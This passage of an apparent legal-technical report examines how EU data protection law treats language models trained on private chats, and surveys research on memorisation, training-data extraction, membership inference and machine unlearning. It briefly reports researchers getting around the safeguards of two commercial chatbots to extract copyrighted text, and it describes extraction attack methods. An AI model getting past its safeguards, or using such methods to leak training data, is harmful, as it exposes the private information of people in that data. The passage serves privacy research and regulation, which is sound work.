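| The same company uses a model that contains personal data | The regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too | Measures up to erasing the dataset, the model or both |
| Another company deploys a model that contains personal data | Depends partly on whether that company properly checked how the developer trained the model | The same measures against the developer, and a separate assessment of the deploying company |
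| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect it | Measures against the original training |

A hypothetical start-up runs the relationship app to which Ben uploaded his chats with Anna. Each message in the file begins with the sender's full name. The start-up downloads a general language model, fine-tunes it on five million of its users' messages without asking anyone, and releases a chatbot called Confidant. It points out that its privacy policy mentioned AI development. But in the EDPB's view, such a mention does not necessarily mean that people can reasonably expect the use, and Anna never saw the policy. The regulator finds that the start-up had no legal basis.

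In the first situation, the start-up runs Confidant itself and the model contains Anna's data. The regulator can impose a fine, temporarily limit the use of the data, or order the start-up to erase the messages it used unlawfully. If erasing only those messages is impossible, the regulator can order the start-up to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Once the regulator orders the start-up to delete certain data, the start-up may not keep using that data in the running chatbot.

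Without such an order, the start-up might still be able to run Confidant lawfully. The regulator would consider whether training and running the chatbot serve separate purposes. If the start-up relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the unlawful training counts against the start-up when the regulator balances that interest against people's rights.

Any remedy also has to be proportionate. The regulator can consider the risks to people, the gravity of the violation, the amount of personal data, whether a measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Deleting Confidant would be easy to justify because the messages are intimate and the start-up could fine-tune the downloaded model again on lawful data. Deletion would be much harder to justify if the messages had been used to pretrain a model that cost billions, even though Anna's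 interest would be just as strong.

In the second situation, a counselling charity installs Confidant on its own server. The charity has to show that its own use is lawful, which includes checking where the training data came from. This check may have to be more thorough when the risk to the people in that data is higher. The charity cannot claim ignorance if a regulator or court has ruled against the start-up. Without such a ruling, the charity may have little information beyond what the start-up tells it. Some high-risk AI systems come with a declaration that they comply with EU data protection law, but the EDPB does not regard this as conclusive.

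Formal findings have a value that negotiated commitments lack, because a company that wants to deploy a model can take them into account. After X's 2024 undertaking, for example, a company that wanted to deploy Grok had no finding to consider.

In the third situation, the start-up makes the model anonymous before releasing it. The start-up still needs a legal basis for handling the personal data that Confidant's new users type into the chatbot, but the unlawful training does not affect that basis. The regulator can still penalise the start-up for the training. The EDPB refers to the same list of corrective measures, which includes erasing the model, but a regulator would struggle to justify destroying a model that no longer exposes anyone's personal data.

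The start-up would therefore probably pay a fine and keep its product. This protects Anna's privacy but lets the company benefit from messages it had no right to use. The FTC tried to prevent that kind of benefit with its early deletion orders.

### How one test can decide the case

Suppose a tester types Anna's full name, a colon and the words "The biopsy is", and Confidant regularly continues with "on Thursday. Don't tell Mum yet." Then the model contains her personal data, and the first situation applies. If this and every other reasonable attempt to extract personal data fails for everyone in the training data, the third situation applies, even though the start-up took the same messages without permission.

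The difference may be partly due to luck. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises evidence that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times an example appears in the training data, and prompt length. If Ben uploaded the same chat history twice, the model would be more likely to memorise Anna's message.

The wording of the test also affects how serious a result is. Someone who must type most of a message to get the rest learns little from the model. It would be more serious if typing Anna's name alone produced the whole message.

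The answer can also change after the model's release. The EDPB tells regulators to consider technological developments, so a new attack could reveal personal data in a model that passed every test in 2025. The start-up would then move from the third situation to the first, even though its model had not changed.

### The Hamburg regulator's opposite view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data protection regulator of the German city-state of Hamburg argued that language models do not store personal data. If so, every unlawfully trained language model would in effect fall into the third situation. A company could deploy one regardless of how its developer had trained it, and people could ask for corrections or deletions only for the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

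The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) rests on two arguments. The first concerns tokens, the fragments into which text is split. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about any particular Mia Müller. The regulator contrasted this with information that the EU's Court of Justice had found to be personal data, such as IP addresses and exam answers, which was linked to a specific person. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

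The second argument relies on the Court's case law, under which information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The Hamburg regulator accepted that attackers had sometimes made fine-tuned models reproduce training data. But it considered such attacks disproportionately difficult and expensive, partly because the attacker needs the original training data to check whether a sentence is real or invented. Bypassing a model's technical protections might also be illegal in Germany.

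The argument about tokens is the weaker one. It has the same weakness as the similar arguments that Scatter Lab made about vectors and OpenAI made about tokens. The EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even if a machine has encoded it in a way that hides the connection. When the Hamburg regulator responded to a similar comparison with encryption, it said that no key can restore a model's complete training data. This is true, but Anna needs protection even if someone can recover only her message.

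The argument about effort is better, because most people who see a plausible sentence in a chatbot's reply cannot tell whether it is real. But the EDPB's test includes what the developer could do, and the developer often has the training data to check the sentence against. Anna's relatives would not need the data to recognise her. The test also includes personal data that a user receives by accident, which takes no effort.

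Contrary to Hamburg's view, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* treats models that memorise personal data as personal data themselves. Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data*, a law firm's analysis, falls between the two. It describes the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so whether a model counts as personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt in a given application. This is close to the EDPB's approach and more convincing than a single answer for all language models, since a hospital's internal summarising tool and a public chatbot receive very different prompts.

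The Hamburg position would be simpler for companies that use other developers' models. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* contrasts it with the view that these companies must examine how the developer trained the model, which it notes would take considerable effort. The EDPB's opinion requires some examination, though it lets regulators expect less where the risks are lower.

### Guidance since the opinion

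Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, sided with the EDPB in 2025. Its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) started from the EDPB's opinion. When it opened the consultation that July, the BfDI (2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft general guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until 30 October. The final version will replace a 2014 opinion that the EDPB had told regulators to use when they assess AI models.

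The draft makes explicit that data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this to the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The distinction could matter most when another organisation deploys the model. If Confidant can produce a sentence about a biopsy but not Anna's name, the start-up may be able to match the sentence to Ben's upload. The counselling charity doesn't have the upload, so the sentence might be anonymous for it.

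A chatbot's replies also reach its users, some of whom may know Anna. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, the newsletter digidata points to the EDPB's basic question of who the data are supposed to be anonymous to. If a company publishes the data, many more people might be able to identify someone. A public chatbot should therefore have to meet a stricter standard than a tool for a few employees, as it already does under the 2024 opinion.

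### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon change some of the rules the opinion depends on. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new GDPR article that would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the idea in February 2026 on condition that lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

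The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the article in a draft of 15 April. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) shows that it was still missing in June. It returned in September as Article 88bis in a leaked text prepared under Ireland's Council presidency, according to *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by ETUCE, a teachers' union federation that opposed the article.

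On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a position that includes the article. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall text. The text is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in October.

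Article 88bis concerns whether the training was lawful. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, because the GDPR requires this when a company relies on legitimate interest. People could also object to any use of their data for AI, whatever its legal basis. The privacy organisation NOYB, by contrast, argues that the article would let companies assume their interest prevails, even for decades-old chats and people who were never their customers.

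Cornelißen's reading better fits the article's reference to the existing rule on legitimate interest. But on that reading, the article adds little to the EDPB's opinion, which already accepts legitimate interest in principle. A company could therefore argue in court that lawmakers must have meant to tilt the balance in its favour. If the courts agreed, Confidant's start-up might have a legal basis for training on Anna's ordinary messages, in which case the EDPB's three situations would not arise for those messages. The Irish regulator's position on private messages would also be harder to defend.

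The Council's text would make a clearer difference for special category data. Like the Commission's first draft, it would excuse such data if they were in the training set only incidentally and the company deleted any it found. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's replies and away from third parties. A developer could then keep using a model that retained some sensitive data, as long as its filter worked. This would not obviously help the start-up, because anyone who collects years of family chats should expect them to mention illness.

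Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that, in an earlier draft, this exemption would not have covered data collected through chatbot prompts. Cornelißen's summary of the October text does not mention such a limit. Under that limit, a company would still need explicit consent to train on what users tell a chatbot about their health. If the limit were removed, the company could argue that any sensitive messages its filter had missed were there only incidentally.

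The Council also wants to write into the GDPR that pseudonymised data are not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. The data would become personal again if the recipient passed them to someone who could. A developer that bought pseudonymised chats might therefore train on them without a legal basis, but the chats would become personal data again if its chatbot repeated them to a user who recognised someone in them.

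The EDPB's anonymity test would largely remain in place. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*, the Council left the EDPB to clarify in guidelines when data count as anonymous. None of the changes Cornelißen describes would remove a regulator's power to order an unlawfully trained model deleted.

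## What a trained model retains of the conversations

A regulator applying the EDPB's anonymity test has to find out whether anyone could get personal data out of a model. Iruda could repeat real sentences from its response database without any memorisation, but a generative chatbot can repeat sentences from its training data only if its weights have retained them. Researchers test what the weights have retained mainly through extraction, getting a model to produce text from its training data, and membership inference, judging from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular text.

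If a tester extracts Anna's message with her name, the regulator knows that the model has retained it and is not anonymous. A test that shows only that her message was in the training set could expose a company that had promised not to train on private messages. But it does not show that a stranger could recover the message, because the tester already had it.

Membership in a training set can still be sensitive. If a company trained a chatbot only on messages from users of a depression app, knowing that Anna's messages were included would reveal that she used the app. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, saw attacks that reveal membership as support for classifying models by how sensitive their training data are.

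*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) defines a text as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation. For example, "Their email address is" might produce a real person's address. Testers often prompt the model with the exact words that came before the text in the training data. In the standard version of this test, testers take 100 tokens of training text, enter the first 50 and check whether the model produces the other 50 word for word (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*).

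Anna's message is about a dozen tokens long, which is too short for this test. A tester could use earlier messages from the same chat as the prompt, but would need a copy of the chat.

### Planted secrets and Google's email model

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed a way to measure memorisation before anything leaks. They planted invented secrets, called canaries, in a model's training data. One was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked all billion versions of the sentence, one for each possible nine-digit sequence, by the probability the model assigned to them, and the planted version came first.

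They turned the rank into a score called exposure, measured in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

| Rank among a billion candidates | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 − 0 | About 30 bits |
| 1,000 | 29.9 − 10.0 | About 20 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 29.9 − 19.9 | About 10 bits |
| 500,000,000 | 29.9 − 28.9 | About 1 bit |

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of candidates an attacker has to try. If the model has learned nothing about a secret, the secret will typically rank near the middle of the candidates, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit. A billion candidates is realistic for private messages. A British mobile number, for example, has nine digits after the initial 07.

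An ordinary user may not see a secret even if its exposure is high. After "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, but the planted number began with 2, so someone who let the model finish the sentence would have got a different number. A systematic search, however, found a planted nine-digit number with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Google had trained it on the personal emails of millions of users. The researchers planted random word sequences between one and 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences. Sequences inserted only rarely had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10 bits, far too little for the researchers to extract the sequence.

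They got a very different result with emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company. They trained a separate model on each of several employees' sent mail, which contained ten real credit card and social security numbers. They extracted three of the numbers within a few hours.

The difference is largely due to the amount of data. Each Enron model was trained on a few megabytes of one person's writing, while a single email was a tiny part of Smart Compose's training data. All these models were small and of an older design, so the exact figures do not apply to current chatbots. The exposure formula still applies, and OpenAI's researchers used it in 2026.

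### Extraction from commercial chatbots

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models. In their most successful runs with the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Direct requests worked on Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

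Newer models have replaced these four, but the experiment shows that a chatbot's refusals and filters do not prove that its weights are free of training text. It is weaker evidence about private messages, because a famous novel probably appears many times in web data, in full copies and quotations, whereas Anna's text may appear once. Even for books, most of the experiments recovered 10% of the text or less.

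A model's reply can also match its training data by coincidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the research model OLMo 2 32B by prompting it with the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. It also did so for about 1.84% of comparable passages from articles written after its training had ended, which it could not have memorised. Prediction alone could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. When the test required 50 matching tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match was much stronger evidence of memorisation.

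Chats are full of short, predictable sentences, which makes it hard to tell memorisation from guessing. If a tester types Anna's name and "The biopsy is", and the chatbot adds "on Thursday", it may have guessed a common day for hospital appointments. The tester can check this by trying the same prompt with invented names. If the chatbot answers Thursday for every name, the result doesn't show that it memorised anything about Anna. Memorisation is a much better explanation if it adds "Don't tell Mum yet" only after her name.

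### Repetition, model size and timing

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects by training models from scratch on data containing planted texts, including biographies and chat logs. Each text appeared between 0 and 256 times in the training data. The models had one billion or eight billion weights and learned from 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

The larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions. The same number of copies produced weaker memorisation when the training collection was larger. By the end of training, the model had forgotten texts planted only in the first quarter, while texts planted in the last quarter were easier to recover.

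After the eight-billion-weight model was trained on 16 copies of a biography in the smaller collection, testers who supplied most of that biography could identify a missing detail almost every time. They were much less successful when they supplied only the person's name. Relatives and former partners are therefore particularly capable attackers, because they already know most of the biography.

The chat logs were harder to exploit. Wei and colleagues had assigned each speaker a username, and asked the models to pick that person's description from ten. The models did little better than chance. When the researchers instead asked which of ten usernames matched a description, the best result was 34%, for chats that had appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. The model had linked some people to their chats, but a tester who asked only the first question would have missed this.

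### Fine-tuning on emails, customer queries and patient records

*TRAP* (2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuned models leaked personal information at higher rates than pretrained ones. More recent experiments show that the risk depends heavily on how the developer arranges the data.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI planted four-digit codes in synthetic emails and in queries from bank customers. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure is 13.29 bits. In the bank experiment, the model had to produce a reply containing the customer's name and code. The researchers left the code in some of the customers' queries and redacted it in others.

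Redacting the code from the query made memorisation much worse. With the code redacted, median exposure reached the maximum by the time each code had appeared 16 times. With the code visible, it was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. When the query contains the code, the model only has to learn to copy it into the reply. When the code is missing, the model can predict it only by associating it with the customer's name or other details.

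Partly filtering chatbot conversations could therefore be worse than not filtering them at all. Suppose Ben types his phone number and the chatbot repeats it. If a filter removes the number from Ben's message but misses it in the reply, and the company trains the model to produce that reply, the company has recreated the condition that caused the most memorisation.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 26,306 real discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The task was to write follow-up plans, so patients' names appeared in the input but not in the text the models had to produce. The researchers then entered the words before a name, plus its first letter, to see whether a model would complete the name.

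Llama 3.2 1B, one of two models in the study with one billion weights, produced 91 correct names, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. But it produced only 15 different names each time, and it had never seen these private records before fine-tuning, so some of the matches were probably guesses at common names. Two of the larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, produced fewer matches after fine-tuning. The study shows that names can leak even if the model never has to write them, but fine-tuning increased the matches only modestly and inconsistently.

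In Llama 3.2 1B, a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each adjustment to its weights about ten times larger. These results are consistent with those of Wei and colleagues, who varied the number of copies while keeping the text the same, whereas frequent names in real records also appear in different places and serve different purposes.

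Further training can make it possible to extract personal information that a model saw in earlier training. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned a model on text containing Enron email addresses, each of which appeared once. They found 177 cases in which an address they could not extract at first became extractable after the model trained on other text with similar names. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, only 10 of those addresses became extractable.

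### Can anyone prove that a message was in the training set?

Membership inference works because a model usually assigns slightly higher probability to its training text than to comparable new text. It is difficult to know how probable the text would have been if the model had not been trained on it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on different selections of data so that they could compare models trained on a text with models that were not.

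Under typical training conditions, a method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data stayed below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is equal to guessing and 1 means the method always ranks a training text above a new one. The score rose to almost 0.8 when one model went through its data ten times instead of once.

Of the 1,000 texts that the method most strongly identified as training data, 713 were. But the researchers could not realistically extract any of those 713, because even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A regulator could therefore have good evidence that a company trained on certain texts even when extracting them from the model is impractical.

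No regulator will train thousands of models for one case, and methods that need less computation do much worse on pretraining data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several on open research models from the Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion weights, and none did significantly better than chance at any size. Fine-tuning data are easier to detect. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a score of 0.74 for a method that detects clinical notes used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. When set to wrongly flag 1% of texts not used in training, the method identified 12.4% of the training texts.

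These rates make a single result weak evidence. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 messages, of which the company used 1,000 for training. The method would correctly flag 124 of those and wrongly flag 990 of the others, so only about one in nine flagged messages would be from the training set.

A whole chat history is more informative. Scatter Lab had an average of roughly 15,000 messages per user. At the same rates, the method would flag about 1,860 of them if the company had trained on them and about 150 if it had not. This assumes that chat messages are as easy to detect as clinical notes, which is doubtful because Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts were often easier to identify. But even a weaker method could show a clear difference over thousands of messages if the regulator could compare them with similar messages that the company had certainly not used.

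Average scores can also hide the people at greatest risk. *TRAP* cites an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. A good average score is therefore not enough to pass the EDPB's test.

### What repeats in a chat log

Most messages occur only once, which lowers the risk that a large model will memorise them word for word, but the details inside them can recur. Over several years, Ben's chats may contain Anna's name thousands of times, her street dozens of times and her phone number whenever someone asks for it. If the exported file puts the sender's name before each message, her name also appears next to everything she wrote.

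Removing duplicate messages does not solve this, because the same details can appear in differently worded sentences. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues trained a model on differently worded versions of the same biographies, and testers could still recover personal details. With many repetitions, the larger model trained on these versions revealed more in response to a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. A model may therefore retain Anna's address even if it does not retain the wording of her messages.

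Some messages do repeat in full. If five members of a family group upload the same chat, the training set contains five copies. Email programs often include the earlier messages in each reply, so a conversation with ten replies may contain the first email eleven times. Carlini and colleagues removed quoted text from the Enron emails before training. A company that trains on mailboxes should at least do the same, and should look for copies across users' accounts.

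The biopsy is harder to assess. Anna may mention it in one message or in 30 over several months. The model probably won't retain the day of the appointment, since the data mentions thousands of other Thursdays, but it could associate her name with cancer more strongly each time the family discusses the subject. A test that checks only for exact sentences would miss that association.

### When extraction fails

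Even if a tester cannot extract Anna's message, the company may have trained on it and the model may have memorised it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

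An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to recover some of the memorised passages, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Under the EDPB's test, a company could reasonably argue that nobody is likely to recover such a passage by repeatedly prompting the model. The argument is weaker for a phone number, because someone with a copy of the weights can rank the possible numbers without waiting for the model to produce the right one.

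The design of the test can also change the result. In the OpenAI experiments, when every planted code appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.36 bits. When the researchers also planted codes that appeared more often, the median for the same codes rose to the maximum of 13.29 bits. Placing codes late in training raised their exposure in some runs and lowered it in others, depending on whether the developer reduced the size of the weight adjustments over time. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore warn that low risk under one test is not enough evidence of low risk under another.

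A failed attempt shows that one method, with a limited number of tries, did not recover the text from one version of the model. The result is more useful if the testers show that their method can succeed. They could plant invented phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, some once and others 16 or 64 times, in messages that resemble the real ones. If they cannot recover even the numbers that appeared 64 times, their failure to find Anna's is very weak evidence that the model does not reveal it. If they recover those but none of the numbers that appeared once, the company has some evidence that the model does not reveal details mentioned only once. It would have to repeat the test after further training, since Borkar and colleagues found that new data can make old addresses extractable.

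## What unlearning can remove

If tests show that a chatbot can reproduce Anna's message about her biopsy, the company may promise to delete it. That promise could refer to any of four operations, and only retraining produces a model that was not trained on the deleted copy.

### Four meanings of deletion

| What the company does | What this achieves | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the stored logs | Future models cannot train on that copy of the message | The current model's weights, and copies in other people's logs |
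| Filters the chatbot's output | Users are less likely to see the message | The message in the weights, and often a copy for the filter to match |
| Alters the weights | The model becomes less likely to produce the message | Possibly part of what the model learned, and any older copies of the weights |
| Retrains without the message | The new model has learned nothing from that copy | Copies the company failed to find, and anything the model can infer from other text |

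The two measures OpenAI described to the Garante, blocking replies and filtering future training data, leave the current model's weights unchanged.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing training data, as retraining does, from only suppressing outputs, as a filter does. It classes most methods that alter a chatbot's weights as suppression, because they make unwanted text less likely without guaranteeing that the training data's influence is gone.

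Another drawback of filters is that the company may have to keep the information it is blocking. To stop a chatbot from revealing Anna's phone number, a filter needs something to compare the reply with. The company could store a scrambled code instead of the number itself, but the code detects only exact matches and would miss a reply that describes her illness in different words.

### Splitting the training data

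Retraining a large model from scratch for every deletion request would be extremely expensive. Exact unlearning gives the same guarantee with less work, provided that the company prepares for it before training. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced the best-known method:

1. The company divides its training data into S parts of equal size and trains a separate sub-model on each. The sub-models exchange nothing during training.
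2. When the system has to make a prediction, every sub-model makes one and the program combines them, for example by averaging their probabilities.
3. When someone asks for deletion, the company removes the record from its part and retrains only that sub-model.

With 20 parts, a single request requires about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. One randomly placed request misses a given part with probability 1 − 1/S, so k requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of parts to retrain is therefore:

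S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

If the training data is split into 20 parts, 10 deletion requests would mean retraining about 8 of them. Sixty requests would mean retraining about 19, so the company might as well retrain everything.

The company can shorten retraining a little further by feeding each sub-model its data in slices and storing the weights after each slice. When it has to delete a record, it restarts from the last version saved before that record was added. This makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average for a single request, and the company has to keep every intermediate version.

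Using more parts would reduce the work per request, but each sub-model would learn from less data. *Machine Unlearning* reports that using more than 20 parts lowered accuracy by over five percentage points, even on simple tasks such as recognising digits. On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 image categories, splitting the data lowered the share of cases where the right answer was among the top five guesses from 93% to about 77%. Averaging the sub-models' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the loss from about 16 points to about 12.

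A chatbot split this way would also have to run 20 models for every reply. A more practical version would keep one shared pretrained model and split only the fine-tuning data, with a small set of extra weights for each part. Either way, the company must choose the method in advance. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can retrofit it to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

*Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola, 2026) proves that for one idealised class of algorithms, exact unlearning needs no retraining on the remaining data. But the result concerns a probability distribution over possible models, and a developer has one particular chatbot to correct.

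### What this would have meant for Iruda

Iruda's training data contained roughly 15,700 messages per user. If Scatter Lab had split the messages at random into 20 parts and trained a sub-model on each, every part would have contained about 785 messages from an average user. A request to delete that user's messages would then have required retraining all 20 sub-models.

Keeping each user's uploads together would have worked much better. One request would have affected a single part, with messages from about 30,000 of the 600,000 users. But if the 300 or so people who prepared to sue in January 2021 had made their requests at the same time, those requests would almost certainly have affected every part.

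With 10,000 parts, the same 300 requests would have affected about 296 of them, or 3% of the data. Each sub-model would then have learned from only 60 users' chats, and Scatter Lab would have had to run 10,000 sub-models.

Grouping by user means grouping by the person who uploaded the chat, which does little for the other person in it. Suppose five of Anna's relatives uploaded their conversations with her, and the company assigned each relative to one of 20 parts at random. Her messages would be in four or five parts. To find them, the company would have to search her relatives' files for her name, and the search might fail if the company had already replaced the names with codes to protect her.

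It would also have to decide which messages are Anna's. She wrote some of them, but Ben may have told an uncle about the biopsy in a chat she was never part of. Bogen and colleagues raise the same question about photographs, asking whether a deletion request should cover family pictures or pictures in which the person is only in the background. Covering only the messages Anna wrote would leave her diagnosis in the training data, while also covering messages about her would let her request delete part of Ben's conversation with someone else.

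### Changing the weights without retraining

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model, so a company can use it without having planned for deletion. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The company puts the text it must remove into a "forget set" and collects a "retain set" of text whose influence it wants to keep.
2. For the forget set, the program runs ordinary training in reverse, so that "Thursday" becomes less probable after "The biopsy is on".
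3. These reversed adjustments also damage unrelated abilities, so the program combines them with ordinary training on the retain set.
4. Engineers stop when the model appears to treat the forget set as if it had never trained on it.

If L is the model's average error in predicting a text, the program tries to minimise

L(retain set) − λ L(forget set)

where λ controls how strongly it pushes the forget set out. The second term has no natural limit. The program can keep lowering the total by making Anna's message ever less probable, long after the model has become useless for anything else.

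Unlearning should make the message about as probable as it would be under a model that had never seen it, not extremely improbable. Such a model would still give Thursday a reasonable probability as the day of a biopsy. If the unlearned model avoids "Thursday" only after Anna's name, the gap suggests that the company removed something about her.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, describe three other families of methods that try to control the damage:

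- Preference methods treat the text to be forgotten as a bad answer and train the model to prefer another. Their objective has a limit, which makes a collapse less likely.
- Representation methods change the numbers that the model computes internally when it processes the unwanted text, steering them towards a neutral pattern.
- Distribution methods train the model towards a corrected set of probabilities for the next word.

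They compared eleven methods from the four families on TOFU, a standard test. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) explains that TOFU's creators fine-tuned models on questions and answers about invented authors. Testers then try to make a model forget some of these authors and compare it with one that never learned about those authors.

Tiwary and colleagues scored eleven methods on whether they made the model forget the requested data, preserved its performance on the retained data, avoided revealing what was forgotten, and gave the company measurable evidence of the change. No method passed all four tests. Seven clearly made the model forget the requested data, but only one of those preserved its performance on the retained data, and that one revealed what was forgotten. Three others failed only the performance test.

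The paper's own remedy greatly improves the scores but would be hard to accept as deletion. It uses the original model to draft each reply, then rejects the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. The original model therefore stays in use behind a filter, with everything it learned from the deleted data.

### Checking that something has gone

An auditor would naturally start by trying membership inference on the deleted text. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows that it can be badly wrong to treat a score near 0.5, which is no better than guessing, as success.

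Researchers fine-tuned two small models, each on 1,000 texts, and then retrained them without 200 of the texts. The retrained models provided a known correct answer because they had never been fine-tuned on those 200. In one experiment with book excerpts, the test still gave a score of 0.257, far from what guessing would give, because it compared the deleted excerpts with texts of a different kind. When the comparison used similar excerpts that the model had also never been fine-tuned on, the score was 0.523.

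The opposite error is more dangerous for Anna. A company that damages its whole model may also get a score near 0.5, because the model now predicts everything badly. Gulati and Wunder therefore require an unlearned model to meet several conditions at once:

- The membership score must be between 0.45 and 0.55, using a comparison that works on the retrained model.
- The model's error on the deleted texts must move at least half as far as retraining would move it.
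- Its error on the retained texts must move by no more than 20% of that distance.
- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, must not rise by more than 10% on retained or new text.

Three approximate methods were tested in the one setting where the membership test was confirmed to work, and no configuration passed. The models had about one billion weights, and the company would have had to remove a fifth of the fine-tuning data, so the result does not rule out success in an easier case. The thresholds for passing are engineering choices, not legal standards. A regulator that looked only at the membership score would have approved some severely damaged models.

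This kind of audit needs a retrained model for comparison, even though unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Gulati and Wunder argue that the auditor needs only a limited number of retraining runs to validate the test, not one for every request. That is realistic for fine-tuning, but if a model learned from the conversations during pretraining, even one retraining run could be too expensive.

### Deleted text can come back

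A model that passes an audit may fail the same test later. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless text can bring back what a model had apparently forgotten. In one earlier experiment it describes, researchers removed a model's knowledge of business questions, then restored most of it by training the model on chemistry. Earlier work had attributed such recoveries to training on related topics, but the paper finds that similar sentence structure matters more.

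This is a bad sign for chats, because thousands of families write much the same short sentences. A company could remove Anna's "The biopsy is on Thursday" from a model, then bring it back by fine-tuning on other users' "The party is on Saturday". This could happen without an attack, because developers routinely fine-tune on new conversations.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Unlearning may lower the probability that the model mentions a fact without changing what it would write if it did. A little more training can then raise that probability again. The theory covers facts learned during fine-tuning, not pretraining.

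Retraining does not have this weakness, because the new model contains nothing to recover. It could still learn the fact if the new data included another copy of the message.

### What an outside auditor needs

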